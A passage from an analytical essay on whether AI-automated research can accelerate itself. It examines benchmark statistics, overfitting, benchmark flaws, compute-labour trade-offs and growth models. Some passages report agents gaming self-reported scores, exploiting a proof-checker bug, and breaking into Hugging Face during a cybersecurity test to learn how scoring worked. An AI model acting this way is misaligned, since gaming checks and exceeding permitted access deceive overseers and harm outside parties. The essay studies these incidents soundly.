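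Each model therefore has to answer 20,000 questions. Even then, a real one-point gain would fall short of the threshold half the time through bad luck. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 39,000 questions. The number rises with the square of the precision needed:

| Real gain | Questions for each model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 1 point | 20,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2,000,000 |

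Most benchmarks are far smaller. HumanEval has 164 questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that software engineers screened for faulty problems, has 500. With 500 questions, two standard errors come to 6.3 points. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, originally had 48 problems in its hardest tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of these in each of two runs, but only four were solved in both.

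Testing both models on the same questions can reduce the number needed, because the models tend to get the same ones wrong and that shared variation cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was usually about p(1 − p) per question. That is half the variance with separate questions, so 10,000 questions would be enough.

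Developers can also ask each question many times and average the results. This removes the noise from a model answering differently each time and leaves only the error from the choice of test questions. When Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, this remaining error was about a sixth as large as the noise from varying answers. At that ratio, 540 questions would be enough if each model answered each one 36 times. That is about 19,000 answers per model, so averaging reduces the number of questions needed but not the computing power.

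Neither method removes the chance variation between training runs. Suppose the true ability of models trained identically except for the random seed has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If each version is trained once, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 0.7 points from this variation alone, however many questions the models answer. Reducing that to 0.5 points requires training each version twice, which doubles the amount of training needed to test an idea.

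### Choosing the best of many attempts

AI agents can try far more ideas than a human team, and this makes the noise more harmful. A candidate with a lucky error is more likely to get the highest score, so the winner's score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If K candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, then

average overstatement = κ_K × SE

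where κ_K is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for ten candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. The table shows the overstatement in points for models near 50% accuracy.

| Candidates | 500 questions | 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The overstatement keeps growing with more candidates, but slowly. It is smaller if the candidates are similar, because they make many of the same mistakes.

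Usually some candidates really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much of the winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of s and the independent noise has a standard deviation of e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²)

With s at 1 point and e at 2, only a fifth of the apparent lead is real. The best of 16 candidates seems about 4 points better than average but is only 0.8 points better. Using four times as many questions halves the noise, so the best candidate seems 2.5 points better than average and is 1.25 points better. A larger test gives a more accurate estimate and helps pick better candidates.

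Hu and Tang tested this on a simple form of self-improvement, in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and model. When a loop used the same 16 test questions throughout, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 unseen ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. One model that began with good instructions appeared to gain 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

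A misleading score does not always prevent progress. GEPA, a program for improving instructions, appeared to gain 38.8 points on one task with 16 test questions but actually gained 19.2. It did no better with larger tests, perhaps because the small test let it try more candidates with the same amount of computation. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve the final results either. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

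Agents doing machine-learning research seem to overstate their gains much less. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, using validation sets of at least 5,000 examples for most of them. They compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had never seen the validation results. The new agent largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can specify a model design and an optimizer, but it can't hold much information about the quirks of a particular test set.

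In another version, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. If there are N possible histories of such answers, the gap between measured and true accuracy is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

except with probability δ. After 50 attempts and seven improvements, N is about 14 million. With 5,000 examples and a 5% chance of error shared equally among the seven improvements, the limit is 4.7 points. Limiting feedback in this way did not make the agents' models worse.

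The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes how overfitting also hurt agents' results on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In earlier experiments it cites, agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had chosen their final entries by true test score instead of validation score. Part of the gap came from agents gaming scores they reported themselves.

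A badly designed test can also give away the answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a first experiment on recordings of Quran recitation in which the report on each failure included the correct label. A higher score could therefore have come from a better algorithm or just from more memorised labels. For the second experiment, the team removed the labels from the reports and set aside 107 recordings for a final test.

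### When the score becomes the target

Adding questions to a test reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Strong selection for a score makes this worse, because it also favours ways of raising the score that don't improve the work (Goodhart's law).

SWE-bench, for example, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests in real software projects, and a patch (a proposed change to the code) passes if the project's tests pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, but the adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points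 below the models' test scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

A loop that selects agents by SWE-bench score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, does not favour the acceptable half. If such selection made the problem worse, acceptance should rise more slowly than test scores. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the difference was much smaller and not significant when the analysis included only the best model at each time. The agents also had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so later models may do better.

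Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a test requires a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentions that name. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark and the best score was already 80.9%, so a model that had never seen the answers would have had little room left to improve.

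But some of the answers had been in the models' training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because higher scores increasingly meant that a model had been trained on the problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later reported similar flaws in another coding benchmark, but also that they have become easier to find.

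Better proxies are possible. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, which scores patches on whether a maintainer would accept them. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model scored only 13.4% on the hardest tasks. This measure is closer to what users want, but senior maintainers had to write the criteria, and developers can now train models to meet them.

### Benchmarks that wear out

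A benchmark also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the hardest tier, up from GPT-5 Pro's 13%. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. The tier had 43 problems by then, so a better model could solve only about one more, which would add 2.3 points.

Part of that rise came from corrections to the test. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that a June audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and that every model's score rose on the corrected version. People wrote these questions and answers, and nobody had proved them correct in Lean, even though mathematics may be the easiest subject to check.

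OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions. There is no sign that this access raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score, because the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI withheld. Withholding problems allowed outsiders to check this, but someone has to keep writing new ones.

Replacing a benchmark makes progress harder to follow, because scores on the old and new versions are not comparable. Even changing the software around a test can make scores hard to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that an upgrade to the tools and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

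### Wu's objection and Patel's reply

Because of problems like these, Cindy Wu thinks Patel skipped the hard part of automating AI research, which is defining measures that a model can't game. Wu adds that a badly defined measure leads to expensive repairs.

In reply, Patel offers measures of general progress that include open mathematics problems, unfamiliar video games and loss on unseen text. Researchers could also train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how long it takes to discover general relativity. Patel adds that a real advance in learning shows up on many measures at once. Using many measures is a good defence against gaming, since a trick that raises one score will rarely raise several unrelated ones.

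Loss is the most useful of these measures for a feedback loop. It gives partial credit for every token, and a test can cover millions of tokens, so developers can detect small gains. A model cannot lower its loss by writing something that merely sounds good. But someone has to choose the test text, since a change might make a model better at predicting web pages but worse at predicting legal contracts. A low loss also shows only that a model predicts what people wrote, including their mistakes.

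ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra that September. Scores also depend heavily on how the tester runs the games. According to ARC Prize, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Patel says GPT-6 still can't do a video editor's job, so a nearly perfect score at new games evidently doesn't bring competence at ordinary work.

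An open problem has no known answer to leak, and Lean can check a proposed proof. But nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is, and a solved one can't be used again, so these problems are a poor way to compare two similar models. The test with general relativity can't show which model is better if every model fails it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calls it highly improbable that a current kind of model could reach the theory from such old texts.

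Patel is right that hard metrics exist, and loss in particular can guide a lot of research. But the audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath support Wu. Experts had tried to make both benchmarks reliable, yet both needed major repairs within about two years.

### Long projects, judgement and safe behaviour

None of Patel's measures tests whether a model can manage a long project. Such tests are expensive. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days and $3,000 in model credit. Detecting a 10-point difference near a 50% success rate takes 200 tasks per model, so comparing two models at that price would cost $1.2 million in credit alone. Researchers would then have to review the 400 resulting papers. The tests could run in parallel, but the results would still take at least six days. Detecting a one-point difference would take a hundred times as many tasks.

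Judgement is even harder to measure, because experts often disagree about which research proposal is better. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that benchmarks can assess only problems that fit on a test, and that progress on those does not imply progress in everything self-improvement needs. For example, a company that had seen only Opus 4.8's TasteVal results would not have expected the model to write such bad research papers.

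Changes in safety are hard to detect because serious failures are rare. Suppose a change raises a model's coding score by 2 points and also doubles the rate at which it does something harmful, from one task in 10,000 to two. With the same two-standard-error rule, developers would need 5,000 questions per model to detect the coding gain and about 120,000 tasks per model to detect the extra harm. Unless they run far more tests of safety than of skill, they will probably keep the change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* similarly argues that automated AI research would by default concentrate on what can be measured, and that this would make dangerous failures worse.

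The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use and that the test can recognise the harm, but both assumptions can be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

### The Evaluation Problem

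Genewein and colleagues see such incidents as part of a general difficulty they call the Evaluation Problem. A self-improving system would need feedback that grows as quickly as its abilities, covers intelligence in general and still works when the system is better than any person. No one knows how to provide this. People could no longer grade the system's work reliably, or at least not fast enough, and a fixed benchmark soon stops giving useful feedback. At best, progress on the benchmark then stops, and at worst the system learns to exploit bugs in the test. Self-improvement might therefore "stall or degenerate" even with enough computing power.

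Progress need not stall, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how serious the problem will be. Some measures still work above human level. Two models can compete at a game, or one can set problems for the other, though such problems may be pointless, as STP's conjectures showed. A goal such as scientific progress is harder to exhaust, but results come rarely, so feedback is slow. Less precise tests can also detect large improvements. A company whose models gain 10 points at a time can manage with a few hundred questions, while one that relies on many tiny gains may be unable to tell which are real.

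Degeneration could be harder to notice than a stall, because scores would keep rising. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. The objectors had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters, who think they could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to do either.

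## Computing power, experiment time and human work

Training and testing models also takes computing power, which limits how fast AI research can go. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes needed computing power only for reasoning. AI research needs it for experiments as well, and some methods prove useful only in large models, where every experiment takes a lot of computing power.

### Three uses for the same chips

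AI companies use their research chips to run experiments, to do the final training runs for the models they release, and increasingly to run AI agents that help with research. Chips running agents are not available for experiments.

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

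AI agents used very little computing power until recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no published figure for the share itself. If it began at 0.1%, for example, it would have reached 10%.

Companies also have to divide their chips between research and customers. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026) that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt of chips, against a typical cost of $10–15 million. He still thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are moving chips from customers to research, because they expect a better model to be worth more than the lost sales. His evidence is that Anthropic's revenue has been growing more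 slowly than its supply of chips, but weaker demand could also explain this.

### How far labour can replace computing power

Suppose AI gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. Research would speed up, but by how much depends on whether careful thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

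R = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is labour by people or AI, and K is computing power for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters at the starting point. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which is usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, each input limits what the other can do, but if it is above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other.

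If L and K both start at 1, then R starts at 1 too. Now keep K fixed, set a to 0.5 and let labour grow. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5)

As L grows, 0.5/L approaches zero and R approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so unlimited labour can at most double the pace of research. At an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the limit is 0.5⁻⁴ = 16. The table gives the pace of research for these and other values.

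| Elasticity | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

Much of the dispute about self-improvement on fixed hardware is about which elasticity is right. Early experience will not settle it, because the difference would be hard to measure inside a real company. With ten times the labour, research goes 2.7 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.8 and 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. But however much labour is added, research at an elasticity of 0.8 can never go more than 16 times as fast as it did originally, while at an elasticity of 1 there is no limit.

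The ceiling also depends on a. A company that spends efficiently pays for each input in proportion to what it contributes, so a should be close to labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With a at one third, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to about 5 at an elasticity of 0.8. The ceiling is also proportional to K, so it would halve if agents took half of the chips that had been running experiments.

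### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing power per researcher. They found an elasticity of about 2.58, which means that a doubling of relative pay leads to about six times as much computing power per researcher. Their estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

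They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. When those models take ten times as much computing power to train, each such experiment also needs ten times as much. This lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is therefore implausible under these assumptions, although it is plausible under the earlier ones.

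The data do not show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which was supposed to vary. The ratio also looks wrong for OpenAI, since Denain and Wu's figures imply that other research computing cost about nine times as much as final runs in 2024. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The higher estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

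Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a hard limit is unlikely to matter early on. Sceptics had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which Davidson calculates would cap research at about six times its current pace. He replies that studies estimating this elasticity typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. The median guess among eight AI researchers in a survey he cites was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

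These arguments are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but only the one about cleverer workers is a reason to expect a higher figure for AI research. Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, partly because a ceiling below 10 seems implausible. A sceptic need not agree. Davidson also says that the choice within this range makes little difference until labour has grown enormously. But with a thousand times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast at a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0.

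Davidson's best point is that K may not stay fixed. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments, yet progress has not slowed. That is true of the world as a whole, but a single company could have kept running the same number of these experiments by increasing its research budget as its models grew.

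Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the two estimates inconclusive and try to avoid the problem. They ask how much each extra point on an Epoch AI index of model capability adds to research productivity. Under their assumptions, progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each point added at least 15%. Claude gained 16 points after Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. That comes to

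4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true average may be lower still. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and they expect the latest points to have added more than the earlier ones.

### Ideas that work only at scale

The production function treats all experiments as interchangeable, but a small experiment cannot always stand in for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the best-known improvements, they could account for only a 7.9-fold gain. Most of the improvements brought less than a twofold gain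 individually, and their combined effect was smaller than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The team then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team estimated that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain. They attributed a further 3.7-fold gain to a rule, published in 2022, for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct.

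The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The team also ran no experiments on training data, another large source of gains. Still, transformers' advantage grew within the range the team measured, so the basic finding does not depend on the extrapolation.

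An automated researcher with a small budget could have discovered the transformer's value in a small experiment, because the transformer was already several times better at that scale. The rule for dividing computing power would have been much harder to find, because it gives nearly the same answer as the old rule for small models and a better one only for large models. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. An agent that kept only what worked in small experiments would discard these methods.

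Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show what is at stake. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms, T its training computing power and C the capability of the resulting model. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

so a tenfold improvement in algorithms is as good as ten times the chips. In an extreme case where better algorithms need more computing power to be of any use, the formula is instead

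C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles the model's capability, from 50 to 100. Raising A further, from 10 to 1,000, adds no capability until the company gets more chips. Automated research could therefore produce many excellent algorithms that nobody can use yet.

But the past may be a poor guide to what researchers would find with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies discovered methods suited to large models because their supply of chips kept growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that would get more out of the chips they had. Agents told to improve a model without additional chips would search for those methods. This is a reasonable reply, though it depends on such methods existing.

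### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Agents could also get more out of each chip by planning experiments better, using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, and stopping bad runs early. If Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 in TasteVal held across a company's research, it would be like multiplying K by 2.3, which would raise the ceiling by the same factor. But the experiments in TasteVal had to fit on one chip, so they provide little evidence of how well agents can predict what will work in the largest models.

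Adding more agents of the same kind seems to help less. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. Contributors to the project estimated that each 1% of speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, and a newer model might go further. Still, the result suggests that a million copies of one agent should not be counted as a million researchers, because the copies may all find the same easy improvements and miss the same hard ones.

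AI companies could measure the trade-off directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough guesses, but managers have seen what slows projects down.

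### Training time, chips and power

Training time also limits the speed of a feedback loop. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, partly because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. At the current rate, leading models would reach that limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computing power since 2018, so companies would then need more chips to maintain that growth.

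If a company spends three months on research and then three months training each new model, Amdahl's law means that instant research would only double its pace. The company could shorten the training by using more chips at once, if it had them. It could also improve an existing model through post-training, or change the harness as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, without repeating pretraining, the longest stage. A feedback loop could run fastest through these shorter cycles, but the base model would stay the same until someone trained a new one.

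Chip supply is growing quickly, but more slowly than software can improve. An AI system might find a better algorithm overnight, but chip factories and power stations take much longer to build. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. For a few years, leading companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could take 70–80% of new capacity in 2028, but only by paying at least twice the usual price. After that, they could gain little more by increasing their share.

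Electricity and local politics could also slow construction. According to SemiAnalysis, builders have largely secured the American data centres planned for 2027, but a long freeze on permits in Texas could delay those planned for 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Such delays would keep K lower, which matters most if the elasticity is well below 1, but they would not stop AI from improving algorithms.

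### Eight times the code

The best-known sign of acceleration inside an AI company comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research, though some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the analysis.

Researchers also read, plan, discuss and interpret results. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code, and AI did nothing to speed up the rest. Applying the production function to coding and other work, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, the value of a researcher's output rises by

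√8 ≈ 2.8

Kwa found that the gain in output hardly depends on the elasticity, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code quickly loses its value without more of the other work, they will shift away from coding. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would cut coding from 50% to about 17% of their time, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Their overall output would rise 2.7-fold. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend more time on coding and would have to code about five times as fast for the same increase in code. Their overall output would rise 2.9-fold.

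The calculation assumes that the new lines are as useful as the old ones, which is doubtful. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also use agents to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate display for a minor result. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code, and half of what remains after correcting for length is barely useful, the real increase is about 2.7-fold (8/3), and the researcher's gain is the square root of that, about 1.6. Kwa thinks the true gain is probably about 2.5.

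Even that is not how much faster research goes, because the researchers share a limited supply of chips. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. With no extra chips, Kwa's 2.8-fold gain then becomes

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

and a 1.6-fold gain becomes 1.3. Eight times the code could therefore mean research that is 30% faster or 80% faster, depending mostly on how much of the code matters. Anthropic could narrow this range by having a model strip the unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left.

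### The work left for people

Other tasks in AI research are harder to count than lines of code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database of occupations, lists more than sixty of them. They include watching a training run for problems, keeping a large cluster of chips working and deciding whether to try a training method at full scale. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are subjective, and some tasks might disappear instead of being automated. For example, AI agents may not need to write memos for one another. But the list helps show which parts of the job a rising benchmark score doesn't measure.

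Reviewing AI output is one of the tasks people will probably still have to do for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test in November 2026 in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from the organisation's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If a person has to check everything their agents produce, the time they have for reading limits how many agents they can use.

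*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this limit might recede. It assumes that tasks in AI research complement one another, so cheap labour on some of them cannot make up for a shortage on others. When the technology improves by 1%, each unit of computing power does η% more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. If people alone can do 20% of the tasks and μ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology lowers that share to

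20% × 2^(−0.5) ≈ 14%

If μ is zero, AI labour gets cheaper but people remain just as necessary. Models therefore have to learn new kinds of work as well as use less chip time. The paper deliberately leaves out limits on training and experiments, but a shortage of chips might still slow down even a model that could do every task.

Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, that organisations will lose much of the benefit of extra agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions, so each additional agent adds less. Lambert therefore expects AI to contribute heavily to its own development, but thinks progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

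Part of this argument assumes that people will keep assigning the tasks. The 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes show that a company can organise a very large team around one well-defined problem, but developing a leading model is less well defined. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, whereas most automated research so far has tried to improve one score at a time.

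Teams also compete for chips, and someone has to decide who gets them. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to let agents run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Lambert calls this a minor source of friction but expects it never to go away. Lambert may underestimate competition between companies, however. If one gave its agents a larger budget and pulled ahead, the others would have a strong reason to do the same.

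## Whether the feedback loop speeds up or dies out

If AI eventually does all the research at an AI company, each improvement to the AI will make the research faster. But the company will use up the easiest ideas first, and the remaining ones will take more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### The basic condition

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let I be all the research the company has done so far. A simple assumption is

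S = I^r

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles each time I doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient.

Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In suitable units, the company therefore adds research at the rate

dI/dt = S

To double S, the company has to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the research now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

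2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At an r of 1.5, the next doubling needs 1.59 times as much research and takes 0.79 times as long. At an r of 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
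|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

With r at 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number of them would fit into

6 / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 29 months

With r at 0.7, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

This model makes growth look too fast in several ways. Labour is its only input, although experiments also need chips. It leaves out the time needed to train each new model and the work that only people can do. It also keeps r constant, although no program can become infinitely efficient. Other omissions make growth look too slow. For instance, companies keep buying chips, and better AI researchers may have better ideas as well as being cheaper to run.

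Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work. Economists allow for this with a formula for the rate of improvement:

dS/dt ∝ L^λ S^(1 − β)

L is research labour. If λ is below 1, doubling L less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of the work is duplicated. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Progress still speeds up if r is above 1, but duplication makes the speed-up more gradual. For example, suppose r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the full series takes 46 months, compared with 29 if λ is 1.

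### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This puts AI exactly at the threshold, but the estimate depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. One cited estimate, a tenfold gain per year, would make r about 2.1. The 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small-scale pretraining would make it about 0.4. Research input is also uncertain, because companies have not published how much of their research spending goes to AI agents. If that input has grown more than threefold a year, r is lower.

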